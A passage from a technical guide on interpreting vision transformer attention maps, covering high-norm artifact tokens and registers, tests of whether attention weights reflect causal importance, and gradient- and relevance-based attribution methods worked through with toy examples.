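Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on more models, argue that the terms are interchangeable only for DINOv2-g. They distinguish the attention map from the feature map, which shows the norm of each output token on the patch grid. For DINOv2-L, they found strong spots in the attention map where the feature map was much cleaner. They call the tokens at these spots high-attention tokens rather than high-norm tokens.

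Some of this disagreement may come from measuring the norms in different layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues took them from the output of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues measured one layer earlier, because they found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, which makes the outliers hard to tell from other patches. The last layer's attention is also computed from the tokens that enter it, so the earlier norms match a last-layer overlay better.

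Baxevanakis and colleagues also found high-norm tokens in small models. OpenCLIP-B had about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more, and even the small version of DeiT-III had them. Darcet and colleagues had already seen them in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so model size alone doesn't explain them. The training method also matters, but nobody has identified which part of it produces the bright patches.

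The distribution of token norms is a better guide to spots in the feature maps than the size of the model. OpenCLIP-B's tokens form two separate groups by norm, and its maps have obvious spots. The small version of DeiT-III has one group with a long tail, which appears as scattered noise in the maps. DINOv2-B has a single narrow group and clean maps. High-norm tokens can play a different role in models that process the image in stages. A probe on the Pyramid Vision Transformer recovered the position of every high-norm token, whereas these tokens had largely lost their position information in DINOv2-g.

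In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) removed the most active learned features from tokens in DINOv2-small and measured how much the model's representation changed. Removing them from registers lowered the similarity to the original by 48%, but removing them from "outlier" tokens, defined as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norm, lowered it by only 0.3%. According to both Darcet and Baxevanakis, DINOv2-small has no separate high-norm group, so these outliers are just the top of an ordinary distribution. The 0.3% drop is therefore weak evidence about real high-norm tokens. The large effect for registers doesn't depend on which features are removed, because removing the five least active ones lowered the similarity by 47%.

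### Background patches that registers leave in place

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that long vectors are a symptom of something else. They don't use attention weights at all. Their patch score is the cosine similarity between a patch's final token and the final class token, which ignores the length of both vectors:

score = (patch · CLS) / (‖patch‖ × ‖CLS‖)

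They then check whether the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box that marks the object. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs with a single marked object where this is the case.

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| image captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |

Registers remove the high-norm tokens but don't move the best-matching patch back onto the object. DINO has no high-norm tokens and still scores far below its ResNet counterpart.

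Shi and colleagues also covered patches in the image and classified it again. Covering the patches with the highest scores, meaning those most similar to the class token, didn't hurt the accuracy of a ViT-B/16, even when more than half of the image was covered, and in some cases accuracy rose by about a point. Accuracy collapsed when they covered the patches with the lowest scores instead.

They attribute this to "lazy aggregation". A single label per image gives the model no information about where the object is, and attention lets any token gather information from any other. They think the easiest solution for the model is to spread information about the object over the many background tokens and collect it from there. Limiting attention in a small model to windows of 4 by 4 patches raised the share of best-matching patches that fell on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered ImageNet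 accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Their remedy is to build the class token from a selected subset of patches during training. This raised the share for the label-trained model from 42.7% to 55.1% and also removed the high-norm tokens.

Shi and colleagues describe this as reliance on the background, a phrase that can mislead. The experiment suggests that the model relies on tokens at background positions, which by then contain information about the dog. If the model recognised dogs by their lawns, covering the lawn would lower its accuracy. The results don't show where the class token's attention goes, since a patch can be similar to the class token and receive little weight from it. But they are a problem for anyone who makes overlays from similarity scores, and a reason not to expect registers to fix every map.

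### How to check an overlay for spots

The first check for a last-layer overlay is to compute the length, or norm, of each patch token entering the last layer, before the rescaling step, and arrange the norms on the patch grid. *SinkPruner* (2026), a method that drops redundant image tokens to save computation, shows such norm maps beside class-token attention maps, and the attention spikes consistently fall on the tokens with abnormally high norms. If the bright spots in the overlay match the norm map in this way, they probably come from high-norm tokens and not from anything of interest in the sky.

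A histogram of the norms over a few hundred images shows whether there is a separate group of high-norm tokens. The cutoffs of 150 for DINOv2 and 75 for OpenCLIP don't carry over to other models. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts a token as an outlier if its norm is more than twice the median, a cutoff that adapts to each model. A percentile cutoff is a poor choice because the top 2% of 196 patches always contains about four, even if none is unusual.

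If the norms look normal and the spots are still there, it helps to check the other layers and heads and to draw the map for several unrelated photographs. Spots that appear in the same cells every time depend on position. Computing the length of the bright patch's value vector in that head also helps, since a length close to zero marks a switch-off sink.

The next step is to compare the overlay with one from a model that has registers. DINOv2 is available with and without registers, but the two versions were trained separately, so their maps may also differ for other reasons. Adding a register at test time avoids this problem because the rest of the model stays the same, and Jiang and colleagues have published their code for doing so. The class scores should hardly change. If the script adds the register at the end of the sequence, the patches are no longer the last entries, so the code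 that selects them needs changing. Whether the register is trained or added at test time, the caption should give the total weight on the patches.

Clipping the bright spots is fine if the caption states it, for example "one patch clipped, holding 33% of the weight on patches". In the example with the dog, the sky patch has 59 times the uniform weight and each dog patch about 3 times. Clipping at 3 times the uniform weight gives the dog an opacity of 0.99, the background 0.11 and the sky patch 1, so the dog is clearly visible beside one bright square. Setting that square to zero gives a clean picture that could pass for a map from a model with registers. But the model still gives a third of its patch attention to the sky, and a reader can't tell that from the picture.

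Spreading the clipped weight over the other patches is harder to justify, because it assumes that the model would otherwise have attended to the object. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images. Removing a sink among the image tokens shifted the attention to a sink in the text instead of the object in question, and barely changed the answers. By contrast, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) improved CLIP's ability to match images with captions by replacing the sink tokens in its last layers with ordinary tokens from nearby. An overlay made this way shows the edited model's attention, and its caption should say so.

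### A case from robot control

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (November 2026) described a model that controls a simulated robot from three camera images. To understand its failures, they mapped the attention from the tokens for the robot's movements to the images. The maps were almost useless because the same few cells lit up in all three cameras and in every frame, and the average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97.

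The cause was the position vectors of the image encoder, which the team had taken from an existing model. One cell's position vector had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. Position vectors are the same for every image, so these bright spots stayed in place whatever the cameras showed, unlike the ones in DINOv2, which tend to appear on plain background. The 12 brightest cells received 31.9% of all the attention to the images.

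Larchenko and colleagues added registers, but the model didn't start using them on its own, and early in training the bright cells hadn't changed. They then initialised the registers with the position vectors of the brightest cells, and replaced each of those cells' position vectors with the average of its neighbours' vectors. The training error rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the maps followed the gripper and the objects, such as a bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

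Their before-and-after pictures show different tasks on different colour scales, so part of the visible improvement could come from how the maps were drawn. They also didn't test the changes separately, and they have no evidence that the changes make the robot succeed more often. They report that the maps, and a count of how much attention each group of tokens receives, became useful for debugging.

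## Whether a high weight means the patch mattered

Suppose an overlay is brightest on a dog's face and the model's answer is "dog". Most people would conclude that the model chose "dog" because of the face. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- The token at the face's position still holds mostly the content of that patch.
- The weight reflects how much the head adds to the class token from that position.
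- What this head adds changes the model's output.
- No other token or head supplies the same information.
- The change favours "dog" and not some other class.

An attention weight doesn't establish any of these. Researchers have tested most of them on language models, and more recently on image models.

### Whether the token still holds its own patch

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much tokens mix in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They passed 408 short texts, averaging 58 tokens each, through the model and trained a linear map to recover the original word from a token's vector. The map still picked the right word out of the text for 93% of tokens in the last layer.

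A token's vector can identify its word even when it draws mostly on other words. Brunner and colleagues also calculated how strongly each token's vector responds to small changes in every input word, and converted these responses into shares. The word at the token's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, another word had the largest share for 30% of the tokens. But 10.7% is still about six times what each of 58 words would get from an even split, so labelling a token with the word at its position isn't arbitrary.

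Image tokens seem to behave similarly. In Raghu and colleagues' comparison, final tokens resembled the input at their own position most, but they also contained a lot of other information. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a single final DINOv2-L token from the centre of the image, and it reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% for the class token. A square 14 pixels wide rarely shows enough to identify an object, so most of that information must have come from other patches. The assumption that a token represents its own patch fails completely for the bright spots in empty background, which Jiang and colleagues could move without changing the model's accuracy.

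Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, trace the mixing to two parts of the network. Attention spreads information between tokens, and the MLP then combines what each token has gathered so that the contributions can't be cleanly separated. Suppose a token holds 2 from the face and 3 from the grass, and the MLP squares the total to get 25. The face alone would give 4 and the grass alone 9, so the remaining 12 depends on both. Rollout only partly corrects for the mixing because it ignores the MLP.

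### How much a head adds

What a head adds to the class token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The lengths and directions of those vectors matter as much as the weights. (The value vector here is the one that results after the layer's output matrix, because that is the form in which it reaches the class token.)

Suppose a head gives the dog's face a weight of 0.6 and the dog's body 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 goes to a token with a value vector of zero. The face's value vector has length 1 and the body's has length 5. The face contributes a vector of length 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the head's output, and the body contributes one of length 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The body's contribution is two and a half times as large, even though the face is twice as bright in the overlay.

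Two value vectors can also work against each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure this by asking what part of the head's total output o comes from each token:

c_j = a_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v_j, o)

The first factor is the attention weight, the second is the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the third is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contributions sum to 1, like attention weights, but some can be negative. For the dog, they depend heavily on the angle between the two value vectors:

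| Directions of the two value vectors | Length of the output | Face (weight 0.6) | Body (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| at right angles | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| opposite | 0.9 | −0.67 | 1.67 |

In the last row, the brightest patch in the overlay reduces what the head adds. If the body's vector had length 2 and pointed the opposite way, the two additions of 0.6 would cancel, and the head would add nothing from two patches that hold 90% of its attention.

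*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, gets very large weights but has short vectors. Its weights and lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled and the model gathered little from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. Where lengths vary this little, a patch with five times the weight of another usually contributes more. The main exceptions are attention sinks with very short value vectors, for which a ratio like the one between the face and the body is realistic.

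Kobayashi and colleagues then compared attention weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors in a model that translates German into English. They matched each translated word to the source word with the highest weight or the longest weighted vector, and checked the results against matches made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran a more direct test on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by a score, set the value vectors of the top tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They left out the sinks because deleting those damages a model in any case. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector helped, and the full contribution score did best at every removal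 rate.

Both studies used language models, but an image transformer computes the same sum, so anyone who can capture the values can draw this kind of map. After the output matrix, the vectors from all heads share the same 768 dimensions, so a script can add a patch's weighted vectors across the heads and then measure the length of the sum. This gives one map per layer that reflects how the network combines its heads, which a plain average of the weights does not.

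### Different weights, same output

Suppose three patches have value vectors that point the same way, with lengths 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of length 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The first overlay highlights the middle patch and the second highlights the outer two, but the class token receives the same vector in both cases.

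Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same head output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the size of the head's value vectors by at least two. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and value vectors with 64 entries, so for every row of every attention table there are at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent ways to shift weight between tokens without changing the head's output. These shifts may have to be tiny if most weights are close to zero, since no weight can become negative.

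One proposal is to subtract the part of the weights that has no effect and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak on the separator token in the middle layers. Effective attention can be negative, so it doesn't work as a transparency mask.

The model computes only one of these tables, and an overlay shows it correctly. But some of the contrast in the overlay may not affect anything the network does next.

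### The "attention is not explanation" debate

The best-known argument over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied models that classify texts, answer questions or compare two sentences. Each model had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text word by word in both directions, followed by one attention layer and a classifier.

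Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. The average rank correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words in the same order. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that handles each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect the recurrent encoder lowers the correlation because it mixes information from different words before attention weighs them.

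They also argued that if the weights explain a prediction, changing them should change it. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and in many cases the output barely moved, even when a single word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by at most 0.01 on the classification tasks. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with the same prediction. But for patients whom the model identified as diabetic from their hospital notes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

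Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search is too permissive. Jain and Wallace had looked for new weights separately for each text, cut off from the part of the model that computes them, so no actual model produces those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried. On film reviews, for example, the imitation classified as well as the original (F1 of 0.906 against 0.902) with very different weights.

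They then checked whether the imitation's weights were any good. They forced weights from different sources on a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and trained it to do the same task. F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, came out as follows:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
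| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| the imitation | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, so they contain information about which words are useful. The imitation's weights were much worse, except on the anaemia dataset.

"Attention is not not Explanation" also tests what happens when a model's trained attention weights are replaced with uniform ones. On a set of news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with trained weights. Attention made almost no difference to the model there, so it makes little sense to explain its predictions with attention. The test carries over easily to an image overlay made from one head, by making that head's weights uniform and checking whether the output changes.

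The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that very different weights can lead to the same predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence that weights correlate poorly with other measures. They disagree about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want it to identify what was responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers one of several possible explanations, which can be enough for someone who only wants a plausible account. Saying that a model made its prediction because of a bright patch is the stronger claim, and Jain and Wallace's evidence is a problem for it.

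*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests only whether weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter, whatever those inputs contain after earlier layers. Serrano and Smith set one weight at a time to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Deleting the highest weight usually changed the output more than deleting a random one, which is some evidence that weights show importance. But in the models they report in most detail, 84% to 90% of the decisions stayed the same whichever of the two weights was deleted.

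They also deleted attention weights one after another until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, deleting the highest first should change the decision after few deletions. Deleting in gradient order often took fewer. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. With a recurrent encoder, which can spread information across the whole text, decisions often changed only after a large part of the weights had been deleted. Decisions changed sooner if the encoder combined only neighbouring words. Without any encoder, attention was about as good a guide as gradients.

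All three studies tested language models with a single decisive attention layer rather than stacked layers of 12 heads, so their numbers don't transfer to a vision transformer. Their shared explanation, that weights are a better guide to the input when the tokens have mixed little beforehand, probably does. By the last layer of a ViT-B/16, patches have exchanged information 11 times. For image models, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends using attention maps only as qualitative visualisations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes the debate as moving from trusting the pictures to intervening on heads.

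### Removing a head

To test whether a head affects the output, one can remove what it adds and run the model again. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) did this in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* for a head with a very suspicious map. They examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays, which often have text stamped in a corner. In one X-ray, head 10 of layer 8 put 34.6% of the class token's attention on a single patch containing such text. No other head put more than 12.4% on a single patch.

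The head favoured the top left corner over the centre of the image in 123 of 200 X-rays. In those 123, the corner patches received an average weight of 0.0164 each, about three times the uniform weight, so the 34.6% is an extreme case.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). So the content of the corner controls where this head attends. A plain grey square would have been misleading, because the head attended to the square itself.

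Next, they removed the head from a classifier trained to recognise five chest conditions, and the prediction changed for 10 of the 200 images. If the head made the classifier depend on the label, the changes should be concentrated in the affected images, but they were about as common there (4.9%) as in the others (5.2%). Only one prediction changed in a second classifier. Removing two more heads with concentrated attention doubled the number of changes in the first classifier, but they were still no more common in the affected images (9.8%) than in the others (11.7%).

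Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe that removing three heads isn't enough because other parts of the network also carry the information from the label. Another possibility is that the classifier makes little use of the label. They reject this because painting over the corner had a clear effect, but that effect was on the head's attention, not on the diagnosis. They also found the head in a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, and training it on X-rays hardly changed how often the head favoured the corner (61.5% of images before, 62.5% after). The head may therefore respond to any small area of strong contrast, and their analysis found that local contrast in the corner predicts its behaviour. Replacing the label with one from a different hospital and checking whether the diagnosis changes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

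A test that deletes one thing at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a model can recognise a dog from either its face or its body. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it, so the test would find that neither matters. The same goes for heads, and for patches whose information has already spread to other tokens. In that situation, the face contributed to the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it, so whether it answered "because of the face" depends on what "because" means.

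The effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage then comes more from the zero than from losing what the head computed. Replacing the output with the head's average over many images disrupts the network less. For example, zeroing the register neurons in OpenCLIP did damage that a fixed average key and value could undo.

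### For one class and against another

A patch that clearly changes the output might push it away from the class the model chose, because everything a head adds to the class token can affect all 1,000 scores at once. Suppose there are only two classes, and the scores without the dog's bushy tail would be 2 for "dog" and 0 for "wolf", which gives "dog" a probability of 88%. The tail may be the brightest part of the overlay, but if it raises "dog" by 2 and "wolf" by 3, the scores become 4 and 3 and the probability of "dog" drops to 73%.

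Attention weights can't show whether a patch mattered, because they are the same whichever class one asks about. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) scores maps on a faithfulness scale where random maps get about 0 and the best possible score is 1. Last-layer attention scored 0.18 by itself and 0.38 when combined with gradients for the predicted class.

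### When a map can support a causal claim

Attention is the only way information passes between tokens in a standard vision transformer, so a patch that got zero weight from every other token, in every head and layer, could not have influenced the class token. Softmax never produces exact zeros, but a head can pass on at most a patch's weight times the length of its value vector. Tiny weights throughout the network therefore rule out a large direct contribution from the patch, unless its value vectors are unusually long. Checking this requires the patch's column in every attention table. A dark patch in the class token's last-layer row isn't enough, because other tokens may have picked up its information in earlier layers.

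The same fact lets a script remove a patch without replacing it with a grey square, which could itself affect the model's output. The script sets every attention score for that patch to minus infinity before the softmax, in all heads and layers, so that no other token takes information from it. The softmax then makes the remaining weights sum to 1. However, the model may never have been trained on images with missing patches.

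A map can also point to a head worth testing. In 2024, the Prisma toolkit's developers tried this on an image classifier using activation patching. This method records a component's output in one run of the model and substitutes it for the same component's output in another run. If the second run's answer changes, the substituted output was enough to change it, at least for that pair of runs.

In one experiment, replacing only the class-token output of a single head, head 4 of layer 11, could flip the answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Layer 11 is probably the last of 12, since tools for such experiments usually number layers from 0, so the change had only one MLP and the classifier left to pass through. In this head's attention pattern, the class token gathers information from the patches with the cat's ears and face.

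This is much stronger evidence than the map alone. It shows that the head affects the choice between these two classes, and that other heads didn't compensate for the change, as redundant heads could easily have done. But the experiment replaced everything the head had gathered, from all patches at once. Tying the answer to the ears and face would require replacing only the weighted value vectors from those patches, then the same number from other patches for comparison. Even then, the tokens for the ears and face would contain some information from elsewhere in the photograph. A single flip also doesn't show what the head does for other cats.

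Jeanneret and colleagues instead changed the architecture so that more of the assumptions hold by design. In their Hindered Transformer, patches never attend to one another, so each patch token keeps only its own content. The class token gathers from the patches in every layer but skips the MLP. Its final state is then a sum with one term for each patch in each layer, plus constants that they divide equally among the terms. Applying the classifier to each term gives that patch's share of the score for any class, and the shares add up to the full score. The resulting maps are class-specific and take the value vectors into account.

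The design lowers accuracy somewhat, which Jeanneret and colleagues consider acceptable. To regain some of it, they merge blocks of 2 by 2 tokens in deeper layers and split each block's share equally among its members, so the maps are coarser there. A patch's share also differs from the amount the score would fall without that patch, because softmax would redistribute its weight among the remaining patches and their shares would grow.

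## How other attribution methods make their maps

Most attribution methods start from a class score and work back to the image, so they can produce one map for "dog" and another for "cat". Suppose a ViT-B/16 is given a photograph of a cat and a dog on a lawn, and it scores "dog" at 6 and "cat" at 4. In the last layer, the class token's attention weights, averaged over heads, add up to 0.30 on the cat and 0.25 on the dog. A raw attention overlay is the same for both classes, and it highlights both animals, the cat slightly more.

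We can work through the methods by hand if we assume the scores obey two simple formulas. In these formulas, d is the visible share of the dog and c is the visible share of the cat. Each is 1 in the original photograph and 0 when grey completely covers that animal.

dog score = 8 × (1 − (1 − d)²) − 2c

cat score = 5c − d

The dog raises the dog score by 8 points, and half of the dog is enough to raise it by 6. The cat lowers it by 2. The attention overlay doesn't show either of these effects.

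### Gradients

A gradient measures how much a score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. The simplest map, called saliency, is the size of that gradient:

M = |∂F_c(x) / ∂x|

Here F_c is the score for class c and x is the image. Saliency takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the derivatives by backpropagation, as in training.

In the example, the derivative of the dog score is 16(1 − d) for the dog and −2 for the cat. With the whole dog visible, the dog's derivative is 0, because the score has levelled off. The saliency map for "dog" is therefore black on the dog and bright on the cat, and because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show that the cat lowers the dog score. Multiplying the gradient by the input instead of taking the absolute value keeps the sign, giving −2 for the cat, but still gives 0 for the dog.

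Integrated gradients, or IG, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference image x′ to the photograph:

M = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x dα

With an all-grey reference, the dog's derivative starts at 16 and falls to 0 along the way. Its average is 8, while the cat gets −2. The two add up to 6, the difference between the scores of the photograph and the grey image. This property is called completeness. A script approximates the integral with a few dozen steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

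The reference image can change the map a lot. If the dog and the reference image are both black, x − x′ is zero on the dog's fur, so the fur gets no credit however the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other choices, such as the average training image or a blurred copy of the photograph, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split a prediction among its inputs. They argue that every such method needs some assumption of this kind and that authors should report theirs with the map.

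Gradients in deep networks also fluctuate sharply between almost identical images, which makes the maps speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the image with random noise added:

M = (1/N) Σ ∂F_c(x + noise) / ∂x

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input removes speckle but not the levelling-off problem. In the example, noise makes the dog's gradient positive as often as negative, so the average is still 0. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on d and c, the dog gets 2.56, and the cat gets 0 because its gradient never changes. Saliency and VarGrad would therefore rank the two animals in opposite orders.

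These methods work on any model a script can differentiate, and they give a value for every pixel instead of every patch. In models with windowed attention, such as Swin, the maps can show traces of the window borders, because the windows restrict how gradients flow between tokens. The formulas are class-specific, but Chefer and colleagues found that these methods, among others, produce nearly the same map for every class.

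### Grad-CAM and the missing gradient

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose later layers produce feature maps, or grids of numbers that each record where some pattern occurs. It gives each feature map A^k a weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over the Z positions in the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂F_c / ∂A_i^k

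M_i = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_i^k)

In a ViT-B/16, the patch tokens that leave the last layer form a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 768 feature maps. The classification head reads only the class token, so changing these patch tokens changes no score. Their gradients are all zero, and so is a map computed from those gradients. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the patch tokens that enter the last layer, which receive a gradient because the layer still passes information from them to the class token.

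Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each feature map over all patches. In a class-token model, the gradient at each patch depends partly on how much attention the class token gives that patch, and averaging removes this difference. A patch that looks like part of a dog may therefore be bright even if the class token gathered little from it. Models that apply a single linear layer to the average of their patch tokens don't have this problem, because the gradient of a feature map is the same at every position. In these models, the map adds up to the score, apart from a constant, before negative values are set to zero.

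Chefer and colleagues adapt Grad-CAM in another way. They use the class token's row in the last layer as the feature maps, with one map per head. Suppose the attention weights in the example come from two heads with these average gradients:

| | weight on cat | weight on dog | gradient for "dog" | gradient for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1 | 2 |
| head 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 | −1 |

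For "dog", the cat gets 0.50 × (−1) + 0.10 × 2 = −0.3, which is set to 0, and the dog gets 0.10 × (−1) + 0.40 × 2 = 0.7. For "cat", the cat gets 0.9 and the dog gets 0. Each map shows the right animal, even though both use the same attention weights. Because negative scores are set to 0, a patch that counts against the class looks the same as one that doesn't matter.

Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass, but it needs a layer with a usable spatial grid. Swin and PVT end in a 7 by 7 grid, so the enlarged map looks blocky. EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, ends in a grid of the same size, but its features vary much less across the grid than Swin's. Nishankar and colleagues think this is why Grad-CAM often peaks in the wrong place on that model. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's simple average of gradients with a ratio of higher derivatives. When attention covers the whole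 image, the denominator can come close to zero, and tiny changes to the input then change the map drastically.

### Attention weighted by gradients

Chefer and colleagues' own method extends rollout by keeping only attention that supports the chosen class. For each layer, it computes

Ā = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A × R)

where ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, and R is a relevance score for the same weight. The multiplication is entry by entry. The method then multiplies the matrices as rollout does and reads the class token's row:

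C = Ā_12 Ā_11 … Ā_1

The relevance scores start with 1 at the chosen class and pass backwards through the network, and each input of a layer receives a share in proportion to its contribution. Skip connections can make these shares extremely large. If a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, the shares of that 1 are 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two totals so that neither can be negative or larger than the relevance that came in.

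A simpler version uses the attention weights instead of the relevance scores, and Chefer and colleagues later found that it worked better in some models. With the two heads above, the map for "dog" is 0.1 on the cat and 0.4 on the dog. The cat stays faintly visible because this method drops negative values in each head before averaging, so head 1's evidence against the dog can't cancel head 2's small weight on the cat, as it did in Grad-CAM.

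Chefer and colleagues compared several methods on photographs with two objects from different classes. Only their own method and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for the two classes, and they found Grad-CAM's maps unconvincing, though they judged this by eye. Their method needs explicit attention tables and a second backward pass through the network to compute the relevance scores.

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, blame the bright spots in such maps partly on softmax, which exaggerates the largest scores. If the class token's scores for three patches are 4, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Leem and Seo apply the sigmoid function to each score separately, which gives 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50. They multiply these values by the positive part of the gradient and add up the results over all heads and layers:

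M_j = Σ sigmoid(s_0j) × max(0, g_j)

Here s_0j is the class token's score for patch j before softmax, and g_j is the gradient for the corresponding attention weight. The map is smoother, but the model never uses the sigmoid values. An irrelevant patch with a score of 0 still gets half the maximum value, so separating relevant from irrelevant patches depends mostly on the gradients. The method also follows gradients only along the class token's path across the layers, so it misses what a patch contributes through other patches.

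Another complaint is that Chefer and colleagues' maps often highlight only part of a large object. To fill in the rest, Sago and Hotta (2024), in *Vision Transformer Interpretability via Prediction of Image Reflected Relevance Among Tokens*, make a masked copy of the image for each patch. Each copy shows the areas most relevant to its patch, and the model classifies every copy. This adds 196 forward passes for a ViT-B/16. The method can also highlight background, because a copy made for a patch of lawn may show enough of the dog for the model to recognise it.

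### Relevance that adds up to the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. It starts with the full score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. At every step, the total should stay the same:

Σ_i R_i (one layer) = Σ_j R_j (the next layer) = F_c(x)

An attribution map has a property called conservation if its numbers add up to the model's score for the class. For example, if the score for "dog" is 6, a map with 8 on the dog and −2 on the cat conserves it, and the map's numbers are points of the dog score. Attention weights also have a fixed sum, 1, but they are shares of a token's attention, not of any score. Conservation doesn't make a map correct, because a map that gave all 6 points to the lawn would also conserve the score.

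For a linear layer with weights W and outputs z, the basic rule gives each input its proportional share:

R_i = Σ_j (W_ji x_i / (z_j + ε)) R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If an output of 6 consists of 8 from the dog's token and −2 from the cat's, the ε-rule gives the two tokens 8 and −2. The γ-rule, a variant, gives positive weights extra influence, which reduces noise. With γ = 0.25 and positive inputs, the contributions become 10 and −2, which are then scaled to sum to 6, so the tokens receive 7.5 and −1.5. Both rules conserve the total, so checking conservation doesn't show which rule is better.

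Attention is harder because a head's output is the product of its attention weights and its values, which both depend on the image. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would credit the full amount to both and count it twice. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule that gives half to each. If the dog contributes 8 points through one head, 4 go to the attention weight and 4 to the value vector.

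The half that goes to the attention weights must then pass back through softmax to the scores that produced them. For scores x, softmax outputs s and incoming relevance R, the rule is

R_i(new) = x_i × (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

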